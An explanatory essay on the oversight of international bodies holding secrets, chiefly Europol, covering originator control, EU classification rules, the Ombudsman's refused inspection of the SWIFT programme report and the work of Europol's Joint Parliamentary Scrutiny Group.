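# Scrutiny of international bodies that hold classified or sensitive information

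## Why international bodies hold secrets and what checking them requires

International organisations hold many secrets, and a large share of them belong to someone else. Europol, the European Union's police agency, stores intelligence that national police forces send it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, stores what governments tell it about their reactors and nuclear material. Governments and parliaments appoint overseers, people or bodies outside an organisation's chain of command, to check it. The facts that would show overseers whether the organisation behaves properly are often ones it has to keep secret. Overseers would face the same difficulty with an international AI project, a proposed body in which several states would jointly develop or control the most capable AI. Its secrets would include model weights, the numbers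 that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model.

In February 2021, Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked Europol for a letter it had sent in November 2019 to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator that checks how EU bodies handle personal data. The letter listed the places where Europol kept operational information (information about particular investigations and people) outside two commercial analysis programs, iBase and Palantir. The request was part of Breyer's role as a member of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, in which national and European legislators monitor Europol.

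Europol (2021) took six months to send a one-page answer. Under a December 2018 arrangement between the Parliament and Europol, which covers classified and "sensitive non-classified" information, only the chair, vice-chairs and coordinators of the competent committee could obtain access to such material. Europol still named the systems, "in the interest of transparency": two tools for comparing faces and analysing images, a system for analysing malware, and the Computer Forensics Network, which it planned to replace. Europol did not tell Breyer whether the letter was classified or sensitive non-classified, though Statewatch (2021), a civil liberties group, told its readers that it was classified.

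### Borrowed secrets and home-made ones

Much of the secret information that international bodies hold comes from suppliers who still regard it as their own. A police force may send Europol a file on a suspect, for example, or a government may show the IAEA a satellite photograph. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) requires officials to give nationally classified documents that enter EU networks the protection required for the equivalent EU grade. It also bars anyone from lowering or removing an EU grade without the originator's written consent, an instance of the wider principle of originator control.

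The body creates other secrets itself, such as Breyer's letter. Europol also writes assessments of the data protection risks in its own work. According to Computer Weekly, Europol told journalists looking into its use of algorithms that it did not have to publish these assessments, partly because the details could help criminals.

An international body's grounds for refusing an overseer depend on whether it received the secret from a state or produced it itself. If a state supplied the secret, the body can point to that state and may have no choice, whereas withholding its own letter is a decision it can be asked to justify. In practice the two kinds of secret mix. Europol's analysts combine files from many countries, and the Council's rules allow for the possibility that a collection needs a higher classification than any item in it. A body can therefore create a new secret by gathering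 old ones, and it may be hard to say whose secret that is.

States that share sensitive information with international bodies have some reason to be nervous. In December 2016 the European Parliament (2016) debated a leak in which a journalist obtained Europol operational data through a former staff member's private storage device. Europol opened a security investigation and warned the member states whose data the leak directly affected.

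### Grades, clearance and need to know

Classified information carries a formal mark because its disclosure could do harm, and legal rules set who may see and store it. The EU has four grades, based on how much harm disclosure could do.

| EU grade | Harm that disclosure could cause | First background check covers | Clearance comes up for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to the essential interests of the EU or a member state | At least the last 10 years | Within 5 years |
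| SECRET | Serious harm to those essential interests | At least the last 5 years | Within 10 years |
| CONFIDENTIAL | Harm to those essential interests | At least the last 5 years | Within 10 years |
| RESTRICTED | Disadvantage to the interests of the EU or a member state | No clearance needed | Not applicable |

A security clearance is official permission, after a background check, to see material up to a given grade. Each state normally investigates its own nationals. Investigators look for espionage, criminal convictions, drug use, dishonesty and anything that could expose a person to blackmail or foreign pressure. For the top grade, they also check the person's finances, schooling and employment. Even with a clearance, a person may see material only if they have been briefed on the duty to protect it and need it for their task, a condition known as "need to know".

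These conditions suit an organisation's own staff better than its overseers. A national authority vets prospective overseers and may belong to a state whose secrets are at issue, although the rules also let states authorise some people by virtue of their office. Need to know is harder to meet, because someone must say in advance what information the reader's task requires, and an overseer looking for things nobody has reported cannot do that. If the organisation under inspection decides instead, it chooses which evidence the overseer sees.

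Sensitive non-classified information is information that organisations keep from the public without giving it one of the four secrecy grades, such as personal data and trade secrets. The European Parliament's 2013 confidentiality rules called a similar category "other confidential information", which includes material under data protection law or professional secrecy. The EU has no single standard for sensitive non-classified information. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 that would divide non-classified information into public use, normal and sensitive, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* (2022). Officials in the Council were still circulating revised drafts in September 2026, according to the document register of the Austrian Parliament. Meanwhile, individual bodies write their own rules, such as the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre's *Security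 rules for protecting sensitive non-classified and EU classified information* (2024).

Ungraded material can be as closed to a legislator as graded material. None of the four harm tests applies to it, so a legislator has less to argue against, yet the 2018 arrangement sends both kinds of material through the same few office-holders. Breyer would have got the same answer whichever label the letter had.

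### Four questions for any overseer

The term "overseer" covers very different bodies, from a regulator with its own inspectors to a parliamentary group that mostly asks questions. Four questions show how overseers differ.

1. What may the overseer see? Breyer could see the names of some systems. A handful of colleagues could ask for the whole letter.
2. Can the overseer find what nobody showed it? Breyer's request described the list as "indicative and non-exhaustive", so even a reader of the full text would have relied on Europol to have put the important systems in. An inspector who can enter a server room and search the network relies on Europol much less.
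3. What can the overseer order? Members of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol may put oral and written questions, once the co-chairs have checked that these are admissible, and may ask for a further written reply if an oral answer falls short. Asking is a much weaker power than ordering an organisation to produce a file, delete data or stop an operation.
4. What may the overseer say in public? Breyer's thin answer was a public document, and Statewatch could print it. Under rules like the Council's, a coordinator who read a classified letter and passed its contents to a newspaper would risk disciplinary or legal action.

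Oversight that is strong on one question is often weaker on another. In particular, organisations tend to grant deep access in exchange for secrecy, and an overseer who may not disclose anything they have seen can offer the public only a personal assurance.

### Routine inspection and reacting to complaints

Overseers also differ in what prompts them to investigate. The standard terms in political science come from McCubbins and Schwartz's (1984) work on the US Congress, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to detect and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking its mandate, and seek remedies from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Johnson (2003)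 gives both definitions in full in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, a study of how Congress supervises the intelligence agencies.

Patrols take a lot of work, because Congress has to read documents, commission studies and sit through hearings. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mostly on alarms. They argued that its apparent lack of effort therefore did not prove it had lost control, since other people were watching the agencies. Later data that Johnson cites suggest that patrols became more common than alarms in domestic policy. One weakness of alarms, according to Bawn's *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, is that the people who raise them are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, so Congress hears from interested parties.

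Secrecy does more damage than bias because it removes most of the people who could raise an alarm. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, interviewed Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called intelligence "a black box" without the journalists, interest groups and academics who follow the rest of government. He contrasted it with the scandal over conditions at Walter Reed, a military hospital, which Congress learned about from *Washington Post* reporters rather than from a government department. Warnings about secret programmes usually have to come from insiders, and intelligence agencies tend to pursue leakers hard. Congress could not stir up public anger over the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails until someone leaked the programme to *The New York Times* in 2005.

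People with the most reason to complain about Europol generally cannot know that they have grounds to do so. *How to request access to your personal data stored by Europol*, a guide from the digital rights network EDRi, notes that nobody outside Europol knows how many people its data collection affects. David Yambio, a refugee who won protection in Italy and co-founded the group Refugees in Libya, filed a complaint in 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on unlawful Europol processing of personal data*, he suspects that Frontex, the EU border agency, passed on information that Europol may have stored. His complaint relies on inference because he could hardly have had other evidence.

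If alarms are rare, oversight depends more on patrols, and secrecy weakens those too. Mike DeWine, a former senator, told a reporter that intelligence officials "answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions". Legislators also have little to gain from work they cannot talk about. Zegart (2011), in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, found that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, including closed sessions, compared with 104 for the Foreign Affairs Committee. The gap is large, though hearings are a crude measure and, as Zegart points out, the mere prospect of one can deter an official. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019), legislatures in parliamentary systems are also less independent to begin with where the government and the legislative majority are the same people.

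### The case for secrecy, and the reply

*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, makes the best argument against international bodies simply keeping fewer secrets. It starts with a government that knows another state is breaking an international rule. Publishing the evidence would help to expose the violator, which they call an incrimination benefit, but it would also let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the publisher, which they call an adaptation cost. A government that faces both is in a "disclosure dilemma" and typically says nothing.

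Publishing intelligence can help its targets hide what they are doing. When Germany released drone photographs during the investigation of war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned which mass graves had been found and had the evidence removed and scattered. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the CIA complained in a 1963 memorandum that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978, as Carnegie and Carson recount in a draft chapter of the book, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They kept quiet, even though they recognised that publicity would help to rally other countries. Blacking out the sensitive parts seldom solves the problem, because governments have motives to lie and a conclusion without its evidence persuades few people.

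Carnegie and Carson propose that an international body keep such evidence secret, whereas the usual theory is that it should pass the evidence on. A government shows its material only to the body's experts, who test it, combine it with other sources and publish a conclusion without the details. To do this, the body needs what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system: graded access to documents, secure storage, and penalties for staff who leak.

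By their count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information confidentially. This shows that demand is wide, but not that the processes work. Their main case is the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The United States had helped to found and fund the tribunal but would not give it intelligence on top leaders. Once the tribunal had procedures for protecting confidential material, American officials shared more, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. But NATO was bombing Yugoslavia when the indictment came in May 1999, so the United States also had new reasons to help.

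The statistical evidence concerns nuclear weapons. Using data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that as the IAEA became better at shielding intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, and the IAEA gained wider inspection rights over the same decades, so it is uncertain how much of the change was due to confidentiality. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, supports the general claim. He judged that effective verification of arms control depends on sharing intelligence, despite the risks to the agencies that give it and the inspectors who receive it.

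The objection is that secrecy also protects misconduct. Carnegie and Carson partly agree. They accept that their remedy conflicts with the goal of open institutions, and that a government can influence who comes under scrutiny by choosing when to share secrets. Secrecy also spreads beyond the material that justified it. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) complained that specialists had spent a decade redesigning the IAEA's safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, without explaining the changes even to the agency's member states. In 2026, Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it* described the Computer Forensics Network, the last name on Breyer's list, as part of a "shadow IT system" inside Europol.

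Carnegie and Carson's case for secrecy is about wide dissemination. Adaptation costs arise when a target, a rival or a market learns something and reacts, and one vetted inspector reading a file in a locked room does not cause that reaction. Their argument is therefore a strong reason to keep a photograph borrowed from a government out of the newspapers, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an overseer. It is a weaker reason still to hide how many databases a police agency runs, because that number does not expose informants. Their remedy also gives no one a way to vet the international body itself. The body's experts vet what governments tell them, and outsiders accept the result because the body has a reputation for impartial judgment.

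Governments can still argue that every additional reader is another possible leak. The 2016 disclosure at Europol came from an insider's storage device, and an overseer's staff could expose information the same way. A state that trusts Europol with a file does not necessarily trust a parliamentary committee or a regulator with it, and states have written that distinction into their terms for sharing information.

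## How states keep control of the secrets they share

Most states share secrets on a condition called originator control, which gives whoever supplied a secret the right to decide who else may see it. Intelligence services also call it the third-party rule. The condition protects informants and methods that a report could expose. It also hampers oversight, because the supplier can treat a parliament, regulator or ombudsman as an outsider.

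### How a request fails

When a member state sends Europol classified information, it chooses the grade under its own national rules. If a Europol analyst combines that information with files from other countries to write an assessment, the assessment takes on the same grade, which Abazi (2014), in *The Future of Europol's Parliamentary Oversight*, calls "derivative classification". The state that supplied the information keeps control of the new document. Officials at Europol and the Council told Abazi that Europol could advise a state to reconsider a grade but seldom did so because it needed the state's information. Europol could act freely only with material from open and private sources, a small part of what it held.

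If a member of the European Parliament asks to see a Europol assessment, Europol must first get written consent from the state that supplied the information. That state may refuse without giving a reason, according to Kartalova (2024) in *Trust and the Exchange of EU Classified Information*. There is no appeal. If several states contributed, each presumably has a veto over its own part.

Many requests probably never get that far. Kartalova, also a legal scholar, explains that intelligence services avoid asking because the question itself may make the supplier wonder what has gone wrong and reconsider past and future exchanges. Europol has particular reason to be careful. One of its officials told Abazi in 2012 that states which lost trust in the agency could go back to dealing with each other directly, and "we can just be out of the picture". A House of Lords committee had already reported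 in 2008 that up to 80% of bilateral exchanges between national liaison officers at Europol took place without the agency.

Overseers therefore see few formal refusals. More often, a director declines to answer a question, or the overseer receives only the public version of a report. When Abazi was writing, Europol produced two versions of its threat assessments, a general one that Parliament could read and a detailed one for police and intelligence services.

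### The legal basis

Suppliers can insist on this condition because sharing is mostly voluntary. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The main exception Kartalova notes is information from criminal proceedings over terrorist offences, which states must share.

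The member states wrote originator control into a 2011 agreement on classified information that they exchange in the EU's interest. Each agreed to respect the originator's consent in accordance with its own constitution and laws. Kartalova reads this wording as a claim of national sovereignty, which makes the consent requirement harder for EU institutions to override than an ordinary administrative rule.

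Article 9 of Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, similarly allows an institution to release a sensitive document only if the originator consents. The EU's Court of Justice took a strict view of this rule in 2007, in a case that Jose Maria Sison brought against the Council. Article 9 covers release to the public, not an overseer's reading of a document in confidence, but Abazi found that EU institutions required the originator's consent for both.

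States' control over the secrets they share can also keep evidence from judges. In a dispute over the frozen assets of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an Iranian opposition group, the Council of the European Union could not give the court its documents because France had classified them.

### The Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme

The best-documented refusal concerns bank data. A 2010 agreement between the EU and the United States allows the US Treasury to obtain data from SWIFT, a company based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks, to trace terrorists' money. Europol checks that each American request meets the agreement's conditions on scope, necessity and proportionality, but it never sees the data that SWIFT then sends. Europol also has an interest in the programme it checks, because the Treasury can pass it leads.

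Europol's own overseer at the time was the Joint Supervisory Body, whose members came from the national data protection authorities. Europol had to give it any document or data file it asked for and let it enter the premises at any time, according to the body's *Sixth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2017).

In March 2011, the body reported on its first inspection of the programme. It found the American requests "too general and abstract" for Europol to judge whether the transfers were necessary, though Europol had approved them all. Statewatch noted that Europol had classified the full report as top secret, so the public could read only part of the findings.

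The inspectors returned in November 2011 and finished a second report in March 2012. According to Statewatch, they noted in a public summary that Europol did not know how much data the United States actually received. Europol would not give the full report to Parliament's civil liberties committee. In August 2012 it also refused a request under its public access rules from Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament. Nielsen (2014) identified her as the person behind the later complaint.

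Officials could more easily find out what the inspectors had concluded. The European Commission (2012) considered the findings of both inspections in its review of the programme with the United States. According to the European Parliament's summary, the review recommended that the inspectors consult Europol and the Commission about the planning, timing and focus of future inspections, partly to avoid "misleading public statements". Europol was the agency under inspection, and the Commission had negotiated the secrecy terms with the Treasury.

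In June 2013 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, received a complaint about the refusal to in 't Veld. In her September 2014 decision, Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, wrote that she needed to read the report to judge whether Europol had applied its access rules correctly. Her statute entitled her to do so, and Europol agreed the security arrangements with her staff in advance. But Europol told her that it needed American permission under "technical modalities" that the Commission and the Treasury had agreed for implementing the 2010 agreement. These barred Europol from sharing any information the Treasury had sent, even the types of message involved, with member states or "other parties" unless the Treasury authorised it in writing.

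Europol asked the US Treasury to allow the inspection, and the Treasury refused. The Americans complained that the Joint Supervisory Body had written a classified report "without US knowledge or consent" and then circulated a public summary without the Treasury's written authorisation. They added that further sharing might damage the trust needed to exchange sensitive information. O'Reilly assured them that she and her staff had a legal duty of confidentiality, so the complainant would learn nothing from the inspection. She also met the US ambassador to the EU. The Treasury still refused, and she closed the case without deciding whether Europol had been right to withhold the report.

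The US Treasury objected to the report being written at all, which went further than vetoing its release. The inspectors belonged to an EU body and had written about how an EU agency did its job. On the Treasury's reasoning, a supplier of information could decide whether an overseer may write down its findings.

In *Presentation by the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly*, O'Reilly (2015) objected to how the modalities came about but did not declare them invalid. She told the civil liberties committee that officials signed them three days before the agreement took effect. Parliament had already approved the main agreement and never saw them. She thought the Commission arguably had the power to agree them, and that an international agreement arguably fails only when it manifestly breaks fundamental internal law. She also told the committee that no one had denied the Ombudsman an inspection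 before in the office's twenty years, and that the Treasury had given Europol a further reason for refusing her, which was that she did not meet the "need to know" requirement.

A Commission official defended the Americans at the same meeting, saying they had a right to refuse, EUobserver reported. The Commission had also written to O'Reilly that the originator's consent was among the most important principles in the EU's security arrangements. In her reply, *My decision in case 1148/2013/TN against the European Police Office (Europol)* (2015), she accepted that the principle matters when someone wants a document made public. But she wrote that an inspection does not make a document public, because the Ombudsman gives no third party access to anything the institution declares confidential.

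Parliament's lawyers advised that the modalities could not limit the Ombudsman's right of inspection, because the EU had not adopted them by the procedure its treaties lay down. But they also advised that Europol was entitled to refuse inspection unless the Americans consented. O'Reilly rejected this second conclusion in her *Letter from the Ombudsman to the European Parliament LIBE Committee* (2015). She argued that if the lawyers were right, Parliament urgently needed to find another form of outside supervision for agencies such as Europol.

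The Europol Joint Supervisory Body inspected the same work again in May 2015 and published its report, which was positive overall but repeated that the programme involved massive, regular transfers of data. Its successor, the European Data Protection Supervisor, examined six American requests from August 2018 to January 2019 and also published its report (EDPS, 2019). The 2012 report may have held more sensitive details, but these later reports show that Europol's checks on the requests can be described publicly, so the subject alone did not justify withholding the whole document from an ombudsman.

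The European Ombudsman's powers have worked better on documents that Europol wrote itself. In a more recent case, she inspected a paper on the agency's future and was not convinced by Europol's reasons for withholding it. She only suggested that Europol reconsider, but she had been able to test its claim of secrecy.

### Is an absolute veto lawful?

Kartalova accepts originator control in general but objects to its "absolute" form, in which the supplier can withhold information even from an overseer. The argument draws on the political theorist Russell Hardin, who holds that you trust people when you believe they have reason to look after your interests because they want the relationship to continue. Kartalova sees the EU as trusted in this way by both its member states and its citizens. Article 13 of the Treaty on European Union requires the institutions to serve the interests of the Union,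 its citizens and the member states, without ranking them, and under Article 1 the EU should take decisions as openly as possible. Kartalova concludes that the institutions must balance these interests, and that an absolute veto serves only the states.

Another argument rests on Article 9 of the same treaty, which entitles citizens to "equal attention" from EU bodies. Only some national parliaments may see classified material, so some members of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group know more than others, and intelligence about some Europeans gets closer scrutiny than intelligence about others. Kartalova also compares the veto with the way EU states trust each other's courts. A state may decline to act on another's arrest warrant if basic standards are not met there, whereas under an absolute veto the EU must trust a supplier it cannot check.

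The balance argument is the strongest of these because it only has to show that zero access is too little, though it does not settle how much access would be enough. It also relies on general provisions about whom the EU serves to overcome Article 346, a specific provision on state secrets, and a court could easily prefer the specific one. The equality argument is weaker because taking access away from every national parliament would give all citizens equal attention but make oversight worse.

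According to Kartalova, Abazi's 2019 book *Official Secrets and Oversight in the European Union* argues that a state that blocks the European Parliament's access to classified information would be failing in its duty of sincere cooperation. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU and its members to help each other carry out their treaty tasks, which include parliamentary scrutiny. Abazi argues that Parliament needs access because it represents citizens directly, guarantees openness and guards fundamental rights.

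In 2014 Abazi doubted how far this duty could reach, pointing out that it had never obliged states to share classified documents and that even the court had not received them in the Iranian case. Kartalova adds that the duty is mutual. Article 4 also obliges the EU to respect its members' national identities, and it leaves national security to them alone. On either scholar's reading, the treaties would have constrained the Commission, which chose to sign the modalities, but not the Treasury, since the United States is not a party to them.

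### Would states stop sharing?

Defenders of the veto say that states would share less if overseers could read what they sent. Article 346 lets states withhold information, and the liaison officers who bypassed Europol showed how easily states can do this. Officials told Abazi they feared that politicians would have "their own agenda" and might not protect another country's secrets. Carnegie and Carson's IAEA data suggest that suppliers consider how a recipient handles secrets.

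The fear that legislators will leak secrets is largely a matter of perception. Abazi found few examples of parliamentary leaks of classified information in the EU, and the leaks that had occurred came from inside the intelligence network. Research on oversight committees in other countries has also found that their members rarely leak. This may be because legislators see little classified information, but that would not explain why committees with access also leak little.

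An agency that relaxed originator control would directly test whether states need a complete veto. Kartalova gives the example of Frontex, which also handles intelligence and has a similar form of oversight, but does not apply originator control in its absolute form. If states still send Frontex what it needs, they can accept less than a complete veto. Kartalova gives no figures on what states share with Frontex and does not describe what its overseers have been able to read, so the example shows that a softer rule is possible but little about its drawbacks.

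Europol's history suggests that states keep cooperating even when overseers can see the information they share. From 1998 to 2017 the Joint Supervisory Body could open any file, including analytical files full of national police data. States did not abandon the agency, which was supporting more than ten thousand cases a year by 2014. According to Abazi, some member states give their own parliaments all the information they ask for, whatever the originator thinks. Those states still take part in Europol. The Treasury reacted to the 2012 summary by refusing access to the next reader, but it kept sending Europol requests.

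These cases suggest that states object less to an overseer reading their material than to losing control over what the overseer publishes. Europe's inspectors had full access for years, and in its complaint the Treasury singled out a report and its public summary. The cases don't prove that a parliamentary committee would be equally harmless, because data protection inspectors are specialists who don't need to win votes.

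### Proposals for change

The most direct proposal is to stop treating overseers as third parties. Kartalova cites Born, Leigh and Wills, who study intelligence oversight and would give a national security service's overseer access to everything the service holds, including material from foreign partners. The law would count the overseer as part of the receiving side, with the same duty of confidentiality, so showing it a file would not count as passing it to a third party. O'Reilly's distinction between inspection and disclosure follows the same logic. However, suppliers would know about the extra readers in advance and could hold back their most sensitive material. The EU also cannot change a foreign government's terms on its own, so it would have to renegotiate them for the bank data programme.

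Other proposals would keep the rule but soften it. Raphael Bossong, a security researcher also cited by Kartalova, suggests that national intelligence services interpret it less strictly for EU oversight bodies. This would need no new law, but a service could change its mind at any time. The EU could also copy national parliaments, several of which limit access to certain secrecy grades, to files that bear on a bill, or to a few chosen members. Europol's 2018 arrangement with the European Parliament already restricts access to a few office-holders. Limiting who can read the information may reassure those who supply it, but it does not remove their veto.

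Abazi favours review after an operation is over, when disclosure would do less harm. Overseers could then judge whether the original secrecy had been necessary, and a supplier who expected that check might be less likely to refuse access for reasons unrelated to security. Abazi admits that the supplier would still decide whether to grant even late access, and therefore recommends that members of the EU oversight body consult their national colleagues and that Parliament build up its secure storage, staff and expertise. Kartalova would go further and amend EU legislation and the agreements between EU institutions to give Parliament some access, conditional or after the event, that no supplier could block.

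O'Reilly's proposals address how the veto got into the bank data programme. She asked Parliament to consider including a clause on Ombudsman scrutiny in any similar agreement, and to confine "technical modalities" to technical matters. The legislature would then have to consent explicitly to any term that limited an overseer's statutory powers.

Legislators now have an opportunity to act on some of this. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity Grid* (2026) accompanies a June 2026 proposal for a new Europol regulation. The regulation would replace the 2016 law that makes Parliament's access depend on originator consent.

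## The parliamentary group that monitors Europol

Patrick Breyer asked Europol for its letter as a member of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, a body based on the EU's treaties. Article 88 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the European Parliament and the Council define Europol's structure and tasks, and requires them to set procedures by which the Parliament scrutinises the agency "together with national Parliaments". They did so in Article 51 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016), which provides for the group and tasks it with monitoring Europol "politically", including the agency's effect on people's fundamental rights.

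National parliaments have a claim to take part in monitoring Europol because the police forces that supply Europol with information answer to national governments. A national parliament can also question its own government's representative on Europol's board. But according to Kreilinger's *A Watchdog over Europe's Policemen* (2017), a paper for the Jacques Delors Institute in Berlin, the European Commission reported in 2010 that parliaments found this route cumbersome.

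### Members, meetings and documents

Each national parliament may send up to four members to the group, and a parliament with two chambers splits the places between them. The European Parliament may send 16. The EU had 28 member states when the group began, so the group could have up to 128 members. It meets twice a year, once in the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency and once at the European Parliament. The two host parliaments chair the group jointly, and a third of the parliaments or chambers can call an extra meeting.

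If the group asks, Europol's executive director and the chair of its Management Board, on which the member states and the Commission sit, must appear or send a deputy. The European Data Protection Supervisor must appear at least once a year. Article 51 sets no penalty for an evasive answer, and everyone who appears may take "obligations of discretion and confidentiality" into account. Europol says the group can "subpoena" the agency's leaders, which is a strong word for a power with these limits.

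Europol must also send the group its threat assessments and strategic analyses, the studies it commissions, its arrangements for transferring personal data abroad, its work programmes and its annual activity report. The group receives the Commission's periodic evaluation of the agency, and Europol must consult the group on the multiannual work plan. After a meeting the group may write summary conclusions. The European Parliament forwards these to the Council, the Commission and Europol "for information purposes", and none of them has to act on the conclusions or reply.

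All of this material is general. Members can learn from it what Europol thinks about cocaine smuggling or how it plans to spend its budget, but it contains nothing about particular suspects or database entries.

### What only the European Parliament may see

Article 52 of the regulation lets the European Parliament, but not the group, request access to sensitive non-classified information under Europol's confidentiality rules and to classified information under a 2014 agreement with the Council. The group's national members have no such right, although they sit beside members of the European Parliament, whose institution does. The Parliament also has powers over money and appointments that the group lacks.

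| Subject | Joint group | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive non-classified information | No right of access | May request it, under Europol's rules |
| Classified information | No right of access | May request it, under the 2014 agreement |
| Europol's budget | No role | Approves it with the Council and signs off the accounts |
| Choice of executive director | No role | May hear the candidate and give a non-binding opinion |
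| Multiannual work plan | Europol must consult it | The regulation gives it no right to be consulted |

The group may request "other relevant documents", but Article 51 makes this subject to the EU's law on public access to documents. Europol describes the group as using "the instrument of a public access request". Legislators whom the treaties charge with scrutinising Europol must therefore request extra documents on much the same terms as a journalist or a student.

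### Where a question about an operation stops

Suppose an Irish senator in the group sends in a written question asking whether Europol holds a file on an Irish campaigner and whether it has shown the file to another country. If the co-chairs find the question admissible, they pass it to Europol, which in 2019 had six weeks to reply. Europol can explain which rules govern such files, but it can hardly confirm that this one exists, because its answer must respect the duty of confidentiality.

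If a police force supplied the file, originator control gives Europol a second reason to refuse. Under Article 19 as amended in 2022, in the text published by the Council of the EU, Europol must comply with any access restriction set by the supplier. The senator can raise the matter again when the executive director appears before the group. In September 2019 Catherine De Bolle, then executive director, told the group that Europol does not become the owner of the information it processes.

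The senator could next request the file, but the public access law again requires the supplier's consent. A colleague in the group from the European Parliament might request it under Article 52 instead, but the 2018 arrangement let only a few office-holders read the file, and only if the supplier agreed. An office-holder who read it, in a secure room, could not tell the senator what it contained, so the question would go unanswered.

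The senator can still ask the Irish government about the file. Irish law governs what the senator may learn if the Irish police supplied it, but Irish ministers may not know the file exists if it came from another country's police.

The 2016 text of Article 51 did not exclude operations from the group's scrutiny, and Kreilinger argued before the group first met that "political monitoring" should not exclude them from the outset. Practice and later law have been more restrictive. *Six Ways to Better Involve National Parliaments in EU Affairs* (Fasone, Lupo and Rozenberg, 2026) notes that disclosure to the group does not extend to ongoing investigations. The 2022 amendments also require Europol to report to the group on some of its activities "without disclosing any operational details". Breyer's request, which concerned a list of computer systems and no individual case, shows that access can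 be refused even to information well removed from live operations.

### The quarrel over size and rules

The European Parliament and national parliaments took about 16 years to agree on how to monitor Europol together, and much of the argument was about how much influence each should have. In 2002 the European Parliament argued that it should monitor Europol and national parliaments should not. By 2014 it accepted a joint group, but wanted to set it up inside its own civil liberties committee, with all the committee's full members and only one representative from each national parliament. Under a compromise reached in November 2015, the parliaments would set up the group jointly and decide together how to organise it.

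A working group from the European Parliament and the parliaments of Luxembourg, Slovakia and Estonia drafted the arrangements. Its first draft, in November 2016, proposed one meeting a year, with two members from each national parliament and six from the European Parliament. The second allowed two meetings a year and ten members from the European Parliament. Sweden's justice committee wanted scrutiny to be "simple, rapid and concrete" and opposed a secretariat, and Cyprus also objected to the cost of one. The German Bundestag asked for four members per parliament so that its opposition parties could have seats, and Poland's lower house asked for six. The European Parliament replied that it would want 16 places if national delegations grew.

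The speakers of the EU's parliaments agreed in Bratislava in April 2017 that the group would have up to four members from each national parliament and up to 16 from the European Parliament. They also agreed that it would work in principle by consensus, as the European Parliament wished. The Bundestag had wanted a majority to be able to adopt conclusions, arguing that the group exercised legal rights of scrutiny and did more than exchange good practice. This was probably the most important point in the negotiations. The group has more than a hundred members, and if it needs consensus, a single delegation friendly to Europol, or to its own police, can keep a criticism out of the conclusions.

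The speakers left several other matters, including the right to ask questions, to the group's own rules of procedure. Kreilinger urged the group to adopt these rules at its first meeting so that disputes about procedure would not overshadow its early years. The group first met in October 2017 but did not adopt its rules until 2018. As the Bundestag had wanted, members may also ask questions between meetings, and Europol must respond.

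The group was still arguing over procedure when it reviewed its rules in September 2019. Thirteen delegations had tabled amendments, and members debated the rules twice at a two-day meeting. One change, passed by consensus, moved Denmark from observer to member with limited rights. Denmark had left Europol's ordinary membership after a 2015 referendum.

### Attendance and the work of a meeting

The *Summary conclusions by the Co-Chairs* of the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol for that September 2019 meeting give a fairly full picture of how the group works. The 64 national legislators who attended came from 36 parliaments or chambers in 26 of the 28 member states, and filled a little over half of the 112 places open to national parliaments. The European Parliament has 16 members in the group, but the conclusions do not record how many of them attended.

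Before the meeting, the co-chairs received one written question, from a member of the European Parliament, and Europol answered it. At the meeting, members of nine delegations questioned De Bolle about topics including the budget, migrant smuggling, Brexit, cooperation with Turkey and the Western Balkans, and the number of women in senior posts. She also asked the parliamentarians for help, as the Commission's budget proposal for 2020 was €33 million and 52 staff short of what the Management Board wanted, and thanked them for their support. Legislators who lobby for an agency's budget may find it awkward to press it hard on its conduct.

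The group learned more from its session on data protection. The supervisor's office reported eight recommendations after inspecting Europol's part in the bank data programme with the United States, and members of the European Parliament and the Bundestag asked about Europol's role in it. The supervisor's representative and the chair of a board of national data protection authorities replied that Europol needed stronger rights towards the company that supplies the data. Members got this answer without reading secret files, because the supervisor's office had inspected Europol and could describe its findings in public.

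The co-chairs write the conclusions, which mostly record who spoke and on what subject. They record that members asked about Frontex, for instance, but not whether the group found the answer satisfactory.

The European Parliament's *Europol Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group* page shows that the pandemic reduced the spring 2020 meeting to an electronic exchange of information, and that the group met partly or wholly online for the next two years. By late 2025 the group had reached its seventeenth meeting, and viewers could watch the proceedings online.

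### What changed in 2022

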